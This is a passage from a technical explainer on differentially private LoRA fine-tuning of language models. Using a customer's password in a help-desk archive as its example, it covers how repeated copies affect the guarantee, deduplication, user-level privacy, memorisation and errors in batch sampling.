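Ganesh's method gave a finite epsilon for nine copies, close to nine times the epsilon for one. Epsilon grew nearly linearly with the number of copies, even where it had reached about 50, while the lemma's values grew exponentially. Nearly linear growth makes sense when the sampling rate is low. Two or more of five copies are sampled in the same step only about twice in 2,000 steps, so the five copies act much like one record sampled five times as often.

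The mixture can also go into the Rényi bound from the previous section. The next table shows the resulting limits for the random password in the example run. For comparison, it also includes the limits from the tighter sum with epsilon set to 3.3, a value derived from the run's Rényi divergences.

| Copies | Limit from epsilon and delta | Limit from the mixture of Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1.4 in ten billion |
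| 2 | 28 in a million | 1 in a hundred million |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.3 in a million |
| 4 | 2.1% | 17 in a million |
| 5 | 56% | 97 in a million |

With five copies of the password, epsilon and delta alone can't rule out a 56% chance of recovery. Including the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps in the calculation lowers the limit to one in 10,000. For "plover-7731-Kite", the mixture gives a limit of about 0.03% with two copies and 10% with five, so repetition can remove most of a human-chosen password's protection even when a random password would still be protected.

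These figures assume that each record is sampled independently at each step. If batches have a fixed size, adding one copy displaces another record, so each copy can shift the gradient sum by up to 2C. Ganesh had to double the noise multiplier to get nearly the same epsilon.

Ganesh also shows that the method gives the exact privacy loss in the worst case. One such case is a model with a single weight, where every copy of the secret pushes the weight in the same direction and no other record moves it. An attacker who sees the weight after every step learns as much as the calculation allows. The reseller sees only the final weights, and the model has millions of them, but Ganesh conjectures that no general proof could use these differences to lower the limit by much.

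When the lemma gives a delta above 1, the reported epsilon and delta no longer rule out recovery, but this doesn't show that the adapter leaks the password. A better calculation for the same adapter may still rule out recovery, and real attacks may fall far short of the limit, as in Stock and colleagues' test with a heavily sampled card number. However, the shop can't assume the password is safe, because VaultGemma's completions of repeated passages show that a model with a small epsilon can reproduce text that occurs often enough.

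### Copies in the base model's training data

Private fine-tuning can't undo an earlier leak of the password onto the web, and the VaultGemma report warns that calling the finished model "private" can create a false sense of security.

If the base model has already learned the password, p₀ is higher. Suppose that model completes "My credential is" with the customer's password 10% of the time. The attacker has the base model, so p₀ is at least 10%, however long and random the password is. At ε = 8, differential privacy then puts no useful limit on the attacker's chance of recovering the password, even though the shop's adapter may not have increased that chance.

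Fine-tuning can make data that a model memorized earlier easier to recover, so a low success rate on the base model doesn't rule out a higher one later. In *Sleeping Secrets* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues took models that had learned 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron archive and trained them further on Wikipedia articles, which made the models worse at recalling the addresses. The researchers then tried to reverse this loss without using any real pairs. They asked each model to generate addresses for a list of names, kept the 50 answers to which the model assigned the highest probability, and trained a LoRA adapter on those.

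This raised the number of addresses recovered from GPT-2 Medium from 42 to 63 out of 100. Across six models, the gain was between 6 and 21 addresses. Li and colleagues also put the GPT-2 Medium adapters on a matching model that had not been trained on the 100 target pairs. It produced 13 correct addresses with or without the adapters, so the gain depended on what the first model had learned earlier.

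With 50 genuine pairs from the same source, recovery from OPT-1.3B rose from 21% to about 70%, whereas the generated pairs raised it to 30%. A help-desk archive with many sentences that begin "My credential is" might have a similar effect on passwords from the base model's training data. Differential privacy would allow this because the effect comes from other customers' messages.

But the result probably doesn't extend to random passwords. The researchers derived the names from the email addresses, so a model that had learned the general pattern could often reconstruct an address. When they paired made-up names with addresses containing 12 random characters, the model reproduced 95% of the addresses at first and 1% after the Wikipedia training. Attempts to recover the addresses raised this to about 2% at most. The password "plover-7731-Kite" falls between these cases because it has a pattern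 but also four unpredictable digits.

An attacker can fine-tune the shop's adapter in the same way. This does not weaken the guarantee for the shop's own records, since further training without those records is post-processing. The guarantee never covered records from the base model's training.

### Removing copies before training

The most direct remedy is to remove the password from every fine-tuning record, which reduces k to zero. Secret scanners can find many credentials automatically, but a customer's password in an ordinary sentence is hard to recognise. Once the scanner or a staff member finds one copy, the shop should search the whole archive for the same string. If a scanner has an independent 10% chance of missing each of five copies, it has a 41% chance of missing at least one, but only a one in 100,000 chance of missing all five and leaving the shop with nothing to search for.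 In practice, the misses are likely to be related, so the chance of missing all five would be higher.

Segal and colleagues note that attacks can often use the surrounding text to reconstruct names and other details that a company has removed. This is a smaller problem for passwords, because an attacker may infer from the context that a password is missing, and perhaps its format, but can't infer random characters that no longer appear anywhere in the data.

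Deduplication reduces k but normally keeps one copy. Exact deduplication removes only identical messages, so it misses quoted replies, which add text of their own. Near deduplication also removes messages that closely resemble each other, so it catches more of these replies, but it misses a password that the customer typed in two unrelated tickets. Stripping quoted text from replies is simpler and removes what is probably the most common source of copies in a help desk's email.

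Near deduplication can also make the reported epsilon too low. Suppose message A resembles both B and C, but B and C do not resemble each other. A filter that keeps A removes B and C. If A were not in the archive, the filter would keep both. One customer's message therefore changes three training records, by adding A and removing B and C. The privacy accounting was based on a change of one record, so the shop would need the weaker guarantee for a group of three. Exact deduplication avoids this problem because, if A were absent, an identical message would take its place.

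Deleting every message that contains a discovered password can have the same side effect, since finding the password in one message causes the others to be deleted. It is still usually worth doing, because it keeps every copy of that password out of the training data. But the shop shouldn't claim that the epsilon from its privacy accountant also covers the cleaning step.

None of these methods proves that few copies remain. Segal and colleagues class both deduplication and the removal of personal details as defences without formal guarantees. The shop can combine them with differential privacy by estimating the largest k that could remain after cleaning and calculating the limit for that number. If the actual k is larger than the estimate, the calculated limit no longer applies.

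### Making the user the record

User-level differential privacy protects all of a customer's records together, so the shop doesn't need to find the passwords among them. In Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, the first step is to cap the number of examples from each user. The company can then train in one of two ways:

- **Sampling examples.** DP-SGD samples individual examples as usual, with enough extra noise to protect a group as large as the cap.
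- **Sampling users.** Each step samples whole users and takes all their remaining examples. In the version that *Mind the Privacy Unit!* describes, the training averages each user's gradients, so that the user has one contribution to the step.

Ganesh and Charles found that earlier analyses of example sampling led to orders of magnitude more noise than necessary. Under their calculation, the privacy loss grows almost in proportion to the cap instead of exponentially. They fine-tuned a language model with 350 million parameters on Stack Overflow posts and on news articles. Sampling users usually produced better models than sampling examples, except in some runs on the news articles with stronger privacy or little computing power. Both methods produced better models than the one without fine-tuning.

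For plain Gaussian noise, μ is inversely proportional to the noise, so protecting five records as strongly as one requires about five times as much noise. A lower cap reduces the noise required but discards more data. With example-level sampling, Ganesh and Charles recommend a cap equal to the median number of examples per user, so nearly half of the users may lose some of their text.

User-level privacy works well for a customer who reuses a password in several tickets, but not for strangers who chose the same password. If 40 customers typed "123456", removing one of them leaves 39 copies in the training data. The attacker would probably guess that password anyway, so a blocklist that prevents customers from choosing it would help much more than adding noise.

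### Changing the password

If the customer changes the password, a copy in the adapter no longer opens the account. Unlike noise or deduplication, this works wherever the copy came from, including the base model's training data, and even after the shop has released the adapter.

The customer has to change the password everywhere they used it and should choose a new random one, because an attacker who recovers the old password can easily guess a small variation of it. The shop still needs to search its archive to find out which customers to contact. If it can't identify them, it can ask every customer who might be affected to choose a new password, but some will ignore the message.

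### Training two models on separate parts of the data

The defence that Segal and colleagues published in 2026 takes a different approach. The company splits its fine-tuning data into two parts and trains one model on each. Whenever the system generates a token, it combines the two models' predictions in three steps:

1. Divide each token's probability by the geometric mean of all the token probabilities from that model. The resulting relative probabilities make it easier to compare the models when one of them strongly prefers a single memorised token.
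2. For each model, keep the relative probabilities of the ten tokens that account for most of the difference from the base model. Replace the rest with the base model's values.
3. For every token, take the smaller of the two relative probabilities, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

If only one model was trained on the customer's password, the other gives the password's next token a low value, and step 3 uses that value. In the Names2IDs test with LoRA, the defence reduced the average number of extracted digits from 9.79 to 0.39. The defence had almost no effect on the models' usefulness. In one test, the smoothing in step 2 lowered the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 45.83% to 45.75%.

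The defence's mathematical limit holds only if at least one of the two models has never seen the secret or anything equivalent to it. If each part of the data contains a copy, both models may give the password a high probability, and taking the smaller of the two probabilities then offers little protection. A random split puts two copies into the same part half the time, and all five of five copies only about 6% of the time. Segal and colleagues kept all copies of a string in one part in their own test with repeated planted strings.

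They suggest grouping similar examples in the same part, and cite earlier experiments in which related defences still worked when the parts overlapped by up to a third. A shop could put all of a customer's tickets and the staff's replies into one part. That would handle passwords repeated in quoted messages or reused by the customer, but not the same password used by a stranger.

The defence also works only if the attacker can query nothing but the combined system. The reseller in the example holds the weights, so the shop would have to hand over both adapters, and the reseller could then run the one trained on the password by itself. The method therefore suits a shop that keeps the models on its own servers, but a shop that gives its adapter away still needs to add noise during training.

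## Training the adapter with DP-SGD

When the shop trains its adapter with DP-SGD, epsilon depends only on the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps. The other settings the engineer chooses, such as the rank, the learning rate and α, don't change epsilon, but they can greatly affect how much the model memorises and how useful it is.

### One message in one training step

Suppose the ticket archive contains 100,000 messages. At a sampling rate of 1/100, each step uses about 1,000 of them, and this step happens to include the customer's. Take a single weight matrix, and let G be the gradient that full fine-tuning would compute for it from this one message. The adapter adds (α/r) · BA to the frozen weights, so the message's gradients for the two adapter matrices are

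- for B: (α/r) · GAᵀ
- for A: (α/r) · BᵀG

Because B starts at zero, only the noise moves A in the first step.

Most models have adapters on many weight matrices. Wang and Zhang (2026) explain in *PRISM* that the usual way to apply DP-SGD to LoRA is to join a message's gradients for A and B into one long vector and clip it. Suppose the parts for all the B matrices have a combined length of 4.8, and the parts for all the A matrices 3.6. The whole vector has length √(4.8² + 3.6²) = 6. With a clipping norm of 1, DP-SGD divides the vector by 6, which reduces the B part to 0.8, the A part to 0.6 and the total length to 1.

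*Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that clips each adapter's pair of matrices separately, which requires different privacy accounting from joint clipping. In a model with 64 adapters, one message's gradient could reach the clipping limit in all 64 pairs in the same step. If the noise in each pair is σ times that pair's limit, the message's total effect relative to the noise can be √64 = 8 times as large as under joint clipping. The accountant therefore has to use σ/8 in place of σ.

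After joint clipping, DP-SGD sums the vectors, adds noise and takes the average. The optimiser, often Adam, then uses this noisy average to update A and B. Adam also adjusts the step size for each weight, but it does so using the noisy averages alone, so this is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

### The rank does not change epsilon

The gradient sums with and without the customer's message differ by one vector, whose length is at most C. Normally distributed noise has the same spread in every direction, so we can rotate the coordinates until that vector lies along a single axis. Along every other axis, the two cases have identical distributions, so the attacker learns nothing from them. This leaves one number per step. The message can shift it by up to C, and its noise has standard deviation σC.

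Epsilon does not depend on the number of adapter weights or on C, because only the ratio between the shift and the noise matters. The accountant computes epsilon from only σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps. Adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 both have an epsilon of about 3.3 if the shop trains them with the settings of the example run.

A higher rank increases the total amount of noise. For one matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the noise vector has a length of about 256 at rank 8, 724 at rank 64, and 4,096 with full fine-tuning. The clipped gradients of 1,000 messages add up to a vector with a length of at most 1,000, and usually much less because the gradients point in different directions.

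Yu and colleagues used this to explain why small adapters suit private training. The noise can move the model only in directions the adapter can reach, so it does less damage to what the base model has learned. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) adds that the gradients of language models are close to low rank, so a few directions carry most of the useful information. A higher rank may therefore add more noise than information.

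The effect of rank on accuracy is less clear. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) tested several ranks on a small model that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, and found that higher ranks can reduce accuracy, especially at a low epsilon. Wang and Zhang tested Gemma 3 4B on twelve language and mathematics tasks at ε = 6. With ordinary private LoRA, the average score was 0.614 at rank 8, 0.641 at rank 16 and 0.636 at rank 32. The score was slightly higher at rank 32 than at rank 8 even though the noise vector was twice as long.

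A low rank can strengthen the guarantee under a different analysis. In *LoRA and Privacy*, Hu and colleagues add noise to the full gradient and project the noisy gradient onto a random r-dimensional subspace. A random subspace with 8 of 4,096 dimensions captures on average 1/512 of the squared length of any fixed vector, so the projection removes most of the message's effect. Their delta includes the small probability that the subspace lines up with the message's gradient.

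The shop can't use this result to report a smaller epsilon, because standard private LoRA with a frozen A adds the noise after the projection. The proof also assumes the gradient is fixed before A is drawn, but in a real run every gradient after the first step depends on A.

### A signal-to-noise estimate

Suppose the attacker knows the direction in which the customer's message would push the weights, and measures how far the finished adapter has moved that way. A rough calculation shows how much this measurement reveals:

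1. The message takes part in about qT steps, where q is the sampling rate and T is the number of steps. In the example run, that is 2,000/100 = 20.
2. Each time, it pushes the weights by one clipping norm at most, so the total push is about 20.
3. The noise from different steps partly cancels out, so its standard deviation along this direction grows only with the square root of T. It is σ√T, or about 44.7.

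The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

q√T / σ = 20 / 44.7 ≈ 0.45

If the message had an even chance of being in the training data, the attacker could tell correctly about 59% of the time whether it was there. With k copies that all push in the same direction, the ratio is k times as large. With five such copies, the ratio is 2.2, and the attacker would be right about 87% of the time.

*The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) proves a precise version of this calculation for linear loss functions, under which a message's gradient stays the same throughout training. Without the message, the attacker's measurement follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²T. With it, the measurement also includes the number of times training used the message, which follows a binomial distribution. The paper calls the result a heuristic for real language models, whose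 loss is not linear.

If we treat the ratio as the μ of Gaussian DP, we can estimate the recovery probability and compare it with the proven limits given earlier for the same run.

| Copies | Ratio | "plover-7731-Kite": estimate | "plover-7731-Kite": proven limit | Random password: estimate | Random password: proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 8 in a million | 23 in a million | 0.02 in a billion | 0.14 in a billion |
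| 2 | 0.89 | 55 in a million | about 0.03% | 0.4 in a billion | 10 in a billion |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.6% | 10% | 0.75 in a million | 97 in a million |

The attacker's true chance can exceed these estimates, which are least reliable at very small probabilities. The formula assumes that training uses the message exactly 20 times, but the number varies between runs. When p₀ is tiny, much of the attacker's chance comes from the rare runs that use the message unusually often. Including this variation raises the estimate for the random password by about a quarter with one copy and by about three-quarters with five copies. The shop can use the ratio to compare settings quickly, but should report the proven limit.

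### How the theory differs from actual memorisation

The accounting assumes that an attacker sees the model after every step. Such an attacker can give more weight to the steps that seem to have included the message, and the same kind of approximation then gives a ratio of q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)), or about 0.59 in the example run. A reseller sees only the finished weights, so actual leakage is usually below the accounting's upper bound.

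Steinke and colleagues constructed examples in which the final weights leak more than their heuristic predicts. In some of them, they designed the training data so that the final weights effectively encode all the earlier ones, so hiding the intermediate models makes no difference. A ticket archive is unlikely to do this by accident, but because it could, the shop can't simply replace the proven limit with the lower estimate.

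The accounting also assumes the worst possible gradient, with the full length C and the same direction every time, and assumes that no other message disturbs the measurement. Leakage tends to be lower with real messages because a message's gradient changes direction as the model changes and shrinks once the model predicts the message well. It also tends to be lower because other customers' messages contain the same words, "My credential is", and push the model towards different passwords.

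Steinke and colleagues tested their heuristic on Gemma 2, fine-tuned on the PersonaChat conversation dataset. The standard accounting gave an epsilon of 8 and the heuristic gave 6.0, but their attack could demonstrate only 2.1. When they instead trained on artificial data in which one gradient was constant and all the others were zero, the measured epsilon came close to the heuristic value except in very short runs. At least some of the gap for real models therefore comes from how real gradients behave, although a better attack might close part of it.

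DP-SGD clips the gradient of the whole record, and the password is only a few tokens of it. The other tokens don't help an attacker choose between candidate passwords, but their gradients take up part of the length that clipping allows. Suppose the password is 8 tokens long, and every token contributes a gradient of the same length in an unrelated direction. In a 20-token message, the password's gradient is √(8/20), or 63%, of the total length. In a 1,024-token sequence, it is only 9%, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 0.45 to 0.04. In practice, the password's share would be larger because its tokens are hard to predict, and it would grow as the model learned the rest of the text. Actual leakage should still be lower than the bound, which allows for a record whose entire gradient comes from the password.

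Actual leakage can also exceed the calculated limit if the password appears in more records than the shop counted, or if the software samples messages differently from the method used to calculate the limit.

The gap between theory and actual memorisation can be large. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on facts about the capitals of fictional places. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per epoch, for 15 epochs. Without noise, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30 it learned only those that appeared 60 times, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none.

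If each repetition is a separate record, group privacy puts no useful limit on recovering a fact that appears 60 times, even at ε = 6. The model still failed to learn it, but the researchers measured only the probability of the right answer after a prompt. An attacker who compares the weights with those of the base model might find more.

### Models with the same epsilon memorise different amounts

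Other private models with similar epsilons have memorised far more than that GPT-2 model. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu and colleagues tested how much memorisation depends on the training settings. They used LoRA to fine-tune two sizes of GPT-2 on about 33,500 Enron emails, with 23 combinations of batch size, steps and learning rate for the smaller model and 15 for the larger. For Llama 2 7B and the fictitious author profiles, they tried at least 60 combinations per dataset. They set the noise for each combination to reach the same target epsilon and repeated the training with several random seeds.

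They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in predicting new text, so the differences can't come from models that learned nothing. For the author profiles, they checked whether the model named an author's genre in any of ten answers. For the emails, they searched for the shortest prompt that made the model produce a secret, and divided the secret's length by the prompt's length. A higher ratio means the model has stored more of the secret.

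The models' scores varied widely at the same epsilon. The spread increased with epsilon and with the size of the model, and full fine-tuning produced a wider spread than LoRA. A regression showed how each setting affected memorisation:

| Setting (logarithm) | Coefficient, GPT-2 on Enron, ε = 4 | Coefficient, Llama 2 on author profiles, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| Number of steps | 0.37 | 0.048 |
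| Learning rate | 0.51 | 0.068 |

The two columns use different scores, so only comparisons within a column make sense. For GPT-2, doubling the learning rate increased memorisation about four times as much as doubling the batch size did.

Guides to private training recommend large batches, many steps and high learning rates because these settings make the model more useful at a given epsilon. Hu and colleagues found that all three also increase memorisation. An engineer who tunes only for usefulness is therefore likely to choose a model that leaks more, even though its epsilon is the same.

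It isn't clear why this happens. The signal-to-noise ratio doesn't depend on the learning rate, because a higher rate amplifies the message's contribution to the update and the noise equally. But a model trained at a higher rate moves further from the base model, which may make it more likely to produce the secret when prompted. If so, lowering the learning rate would protect less against an attacker who holds the weights than against one who can only prompt the model, since the first can multiply the adapter's update by any factor before prompting.

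Hu and colleagues calculated the privacy guarantees for three runs of 150, 500 and 2,000 steps, each with enough noise to reach ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶. At smaller deltas, the longest run had the lowest epsilon. Very small deltas matter most for strong passwords, so the proven limit on recovering a random password should be tightest for the longest run. Measured memorisation, however, increased with the number of steps.

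These experiments show which settings tend to increase memorisation, but not how often a password from a single message would leak. Each of the 13 Enron secrets appeared in 24 to 925 emails, and the researchers selected strings that a model trained without noise could reproduce. The author profiles also repeated the genres, and the base model could already name 13.5% of them.

### Choosing the settings

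The noise in the averaged gradient is σC divided by the batch size. If the shop doubles both the batch size and the noise multiplier, this noise stays the same, and so does the ratio of 0.45 for the finished weights. The ratio for someone who sees every step falls from 0.59 to 0.48, which lowers the reported epsilon. Training then takes twice as much computation. In experiments with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, Ramesh and colleagues used batches of 4,096 sequences for private training and 8 for ordinary training.

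**Steps.** With the noise fixed, doubling the number of steps raises the signal-to-noise ratio by 41%. For the same total computation, Hu and colleagues found less memorisation with larger batches and fewer steps.

They also recommend a lower learning rate with more computation over a higher one with less, provided the product of batch size, steps and learning rate stays the same. The models they selected using these rules memorised much less than the ones they would have chosen for usefulness alone.

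**Alpha.** Ramesh and colleagues set α to 512 for private training and 32 for ordinary training, at rank 4, so the adapter's multiplier α/r was 128 and 8 respectively. They chose the larger α for private training to strengthen the adapter's contribution without increasing the noise added to the gradients. A larger α lengthens the gradients, which helps messages whose gradients are shorter than C, but clipping removes any further gain once a gradient reaches C. The larger multiplier also amplifies the noise already accumulated in A and B, so a high α acts partly like a high learning rate and may increase memorisation in the same way.

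The noise grows in proportion to the clipping norm C, so C doesn't affect ε. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* reports that a larger C worked better at ε = 1 and a smaller one at ε = 8, although the differences in accuracy were small.

If the shop chooses the final settings by comparing trial runs on the real archive, each run uses some of the privacy budget. Hu and colleagues followed common practice and did not count such runs in their epsilon. The shop can avoid using the budget this way by tuning the settings on public support conversations.

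### Freezing A, PRISM and tensor-train LoRA

The model uses the product BA, but ordinary private LoRA adds noise to B and A separately. If N_B and N_A are the two noise matrices, the product becomes

(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + N_B·A + B·N_A + N_B·N_A

The last term multiplies noise by noise. The two middle terms depend on how large the numbers in A and B are, which is partly arbitrary. If we double every number in A and halve every number in B, the product BA and the model's behavior stay the same, but N_B·A doubles. Clipping also affects the two versions differently, because rescaling changes the lengths of their gradients.

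Freezing A removes the last term and B·N_A, but the size of the remaining noise still depends on the scale of A. Freezing A also limits what the adapter can learn. In Wang and Zhang's tests at ε = 6, the average score over the twelve tasks was 0.589 with A frozen and 0.641 with both matrices trained.

PRISM, Wang and Zhang's own method, clips and adds noise to the change in the product itself:

1. For each message, keep only the part of the gradient G that small changes to A and B could produce.
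2. Measure the length of this part across all adapters, and clip it to C.
3. Add noise only in the directions that small changes to A and B could produce.
4. Replace the result with the closest matrix of rank r, and split it into a new A and B.

Rescaling A and B no longer affects the clipping or the noise. For an m × n weight matrix and a rank-r adapter, the squared length of the noise averages r(m + n − r), with length measured in units of σC. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 8, the length is about 256, nearly the same as that of the noise ordinary private LoRA adds to the two adapter matrices before multiplying them.

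At ε = 6, PRISM's average score was 0.690, compared with 0.674 for LoRA+, a version of LoRA that gives B a higher learning rate than A. PRISM had the best average at each of the three ranks tested, but each training step took twice as long. The same accountant calculates PRISM's epsilon from the same three settings as before, so PRISM can make the model more useful at a given epsilon but doesn't lower the limit on recovering a password.

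*Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (Kunwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the adapter smaller with tensor-train LoRA, which replaces LoRA's two matrices with a chain of small three-dimensional arrays. For a GPT-2 weight matrix of 768 × 2,304, the paper's example uses seven arrays with 324 numbers in total, while ordinary LoRA at rank 2 would need 6,144. Fewer weights mean a shorter noise vector. On Enron emails at ε = 0.5, the smaller adapter had a perplexity of 27.5, compared with 29.3 for ordinary LoRA.

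The smaller adapter also leaked less in a membership inference attack. As epsilon rose from 0.5 to 5, the attack's AUC rose from 0.525 to 0.584 against ordinary LoRA, but only from 0.514 to 0.520 against tensor-train LoRA. But without differential privacy, the attack reached an AUC of 0.887 even against the smaller adapter, so shrinking the adapter does not remove the need for noise. Both designs have the same proven guarantee at each epsilon.

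### The cost in accuracy

Differential privacy usually makes the model less accurate. In early experiments, Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy was 90.2% without privacy and 87.8% at ε = 6.7. The smaller RoBERTa-Base lost more, falling from 87.6% to 83.5%. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the noise to hurt larger models more.

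The gap was wider in Wang and Zhang's more varied tests on Gemma 3 4B. The best non-private method averaged 0.782, while the best private method averaged 0.690 at ε = 6 and 0.680 at ε = 3. Most of the loss had occurred by ε = 6, and halving ε lowered the average by only another 0.01.

Average scores can hide a problem that matters to a help desk. Ramesh and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, most of which didn't exist when GPT-J's original training data ended. They asked the model to write articles on those topics, split its answers into single claims, and had another language model check each claim against Wikipedia.

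| Model | Correct claims, AI topics |
|---|---|
| Base model | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At ε = 8, fine-tuning did not improve on the base model, and the model made up details instead of leaving them out. The differences were modest, and the difference between ε = 16 and no privacy was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged the results by topic. But human reviewers found a similar pattern. In the more accurate articles, the source supported 54% of the claims from the model without privacy and 32% of those from the model at ε = 16.

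Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise flattens the model's predictions by moving some probability from correct words to incorrect ones. Knowledge from the original training was largely unaffected. On many of the science topics they also tested, the private model had lower perplexity even though the model without privacy was more accurate on average. A team that measured only perplexity could therefore miss the loss of accuracy.

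For the help desk, the loss should be smallest for writing style and for procedures that appear in thousands of tickets. A product detail that appears in only three tickets is as hard for the adapter to learn as a password that appears in three. The shop can instead copy such details from its public product pages into the prompt.

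## Checking that the code delivers the reported epsilon

The accountant reports the same epsilon whether or not the program applies the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps correctly. NIST's guidelines describe a privacy guarantee as a pyramid, with epsilon and the privacy unit at the top, supported by correct algorithms and data security. The checks below start with sampling because a common sampling mismatch can raise the example run's epsilon from 3.3 to about 31 while the model seems to work normally.

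### Shuffled batches

The example run's epsilon assumes Poisson sampling, in which each message joins each batch independently with probability 1/100. Most training programs instead shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale implementations still use shuffling because it is more efficient.

The error can be large. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, compared Poisson sampling with shuffling over 10,000 steps and a single pass through the data, with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and a delta of one in a million. Epsilon was below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. With the data in a fixed order, it would have been about 11.00, so shuffling added almost no protection.

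Equal batch sizes cause the problem. Suppose the customer's message pushes the weights forwards by one clipping norm and every other message pushes them backwards by the same amount. A batch of 1,000 messages adds up to −1,000 without the customer's message and −998 with it. If a blank replaces the customer's message, that batch adds up to −999. In either case, one batch has a different total from the rest. When the noise is low, the attacker can find that batch, which removes most of the protection that sampling provides.

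Some programs shuffle the training data once and use the same order in every pass. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) derives a lower bound on epsilon for this case. With the settings of the example run, which makes 20 passes of 100 steps, the formula gives about 31. At that epsilon, the limit on the chance of recovering "plover-7731-Kite" rises from 23 in a million to 39%, and the limit for the random password rises from 1.4 in ten billion to 0.5%.

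An epsilon of 31 is also a valid upper limit for any program that uses each message exactly once per pass, so a team that has already trained with shuffled batches can still report it. Reshuffling before every pass may give better protection, but there is no way to calculate a tight bound on the improvement.

Other programs draw a fresh batch of exactly 1,000 messages at each step. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) proves that this method needs twice as much noise as Poisson sampling. In the paper's example, with 10,000 steps, a sampling rate of 1/1,000 and a noise multiplier of 0.8, epsilon is 0.96 with Poisson sampling and 15.26 with fixed-size batches. In the example run, the order-2 Rényi bound for "plover-7731-Kite" would rise from 0.12% to about 20%.

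In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) used attacks to confirm that these gaps can occur. Shuffled training leaked up to four times the epsilon calculated for Poisson sampling. Some programs split the data into batches first and then shuffle only the order of the batches. For this variant, the attacks measured an epsilon of 1.0 when the calculated value was 0.1.

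The largest gaps appeared with small batches and very well-informed attackers. When a somewhat weaker attacker tested a model with a calculated epsilon of 1, the measured epsilon was 3.46 for batches of 100 and 0.96 for batches of 1,000. So the reseller may gain little from the shop's shuffling, but the shop can't use that to justify reporting the Poisson epsilon.

An engineer can detect the mismatch by counting the messages in each batch. With Poisson sampling, about 95% of batches in the example run should contain between 938 and 1,062 messages. If every batch contains exactly 1,000, the program is using another sampling method. The engineer should also check the size of the shuffling buffer, because common data loaders shuffle uniformly only if the buffer holds the whole dataset.

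### Random allocation

A small change to a shuffling program removes most of the problem. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that puts each message into one randomly chosen batch per pass, independently of the others, so the other messages no longer reveal where the customer's message went. The program can do this by shuffling as before and then drawing the batch sizes at random. In practical settings, the method protects privacy about as well as Poisson sampling or better, and the resulting models are about as accurate as with ordinary shuffling.

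At first, the researchers had to estimate epsilon by simulation, which works poorly at very small deltas. Feldman and Shenfeld (2026) calculate it directly in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*. Their method took 0.012 seconds for the central step of a calculation that typically took over an hour at high accuracy. They report that such methods, known generally as random allocation, are slightly more private than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings.

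A team that uses random allocation with a Poisson accountant may still get a valid privacy bound. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (Che and Xu, 2026) proves that, in the direction that matters for recovery, the Rényi divergences for Poisson sampling are upper limits on those for random allocation at every whole-number order of 2 or more. The limits in the earlier Rényi table therefore also hold for random allocation. At order 2, the divergence for the example run is 0.341 with random allocation and 0.344 with Poisson sampling.

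Che and Xu show that the Poisson curve understates the risk of random allocation where delta is around 1%. Epsilons reported at a delta of one in 100,000 or below are normally unaffected, but an accountant that combines the Poisson curve with other training runs can produce an invalid result. It should use a curve calculated for random allocation.

Neither method can compensate for too little noise. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) describes a threshold below which one pass can't come close to perfect privacy. With 100 steps per pass, the threshold is a noise multiplier of about 0.33.

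Variable batch sizes are awkward for hardware that needs a fixed size. *Scalable DP-SGD* therefore sets a maximum size, drops random messages from larger batches, and pads smaller ones with blanks. The accountant adds a small amount to delta for the chance that a batch exceeds the maximum. In the example run, a maximum of 1,300 adds less than one in ten trillion to delta.

### Clipping and packing

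A batch of 1,000 messages often doesn't fit into a graphics card's memory, so the program processes it in chunks and adds up the gradients. It must still clip each message's gradient separately and add noise only once, to the total.

Suppose the program instead averages the gradients in each chunk of 20 messages, clips that average to C, and then averages the 50 chunks. One message can reverse the direction of its chunk's average, changing it by up to 2C and the final average by up to C/25. The noise on the final average has a standard deviation of C/1,000. One message can therefore move the final average by up to 40 standard deviations, but the accountant's calculation is valid only for shifts of at most one.

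The engineer can test the clipping with the noise switched off and the weights held fixed. Removing one message should change the clipped sum by no more than C, and changing the chunk size should leave the sum the same. To test the noise, the engineer can switch it on and run a batch of blanks. Each coordinate of the sum should then have a standard deviation of σC. If the program adds noise to every chunk, the standard deviation will be about seven times too large. The extra noise doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it makes the model less accurate than necessary.

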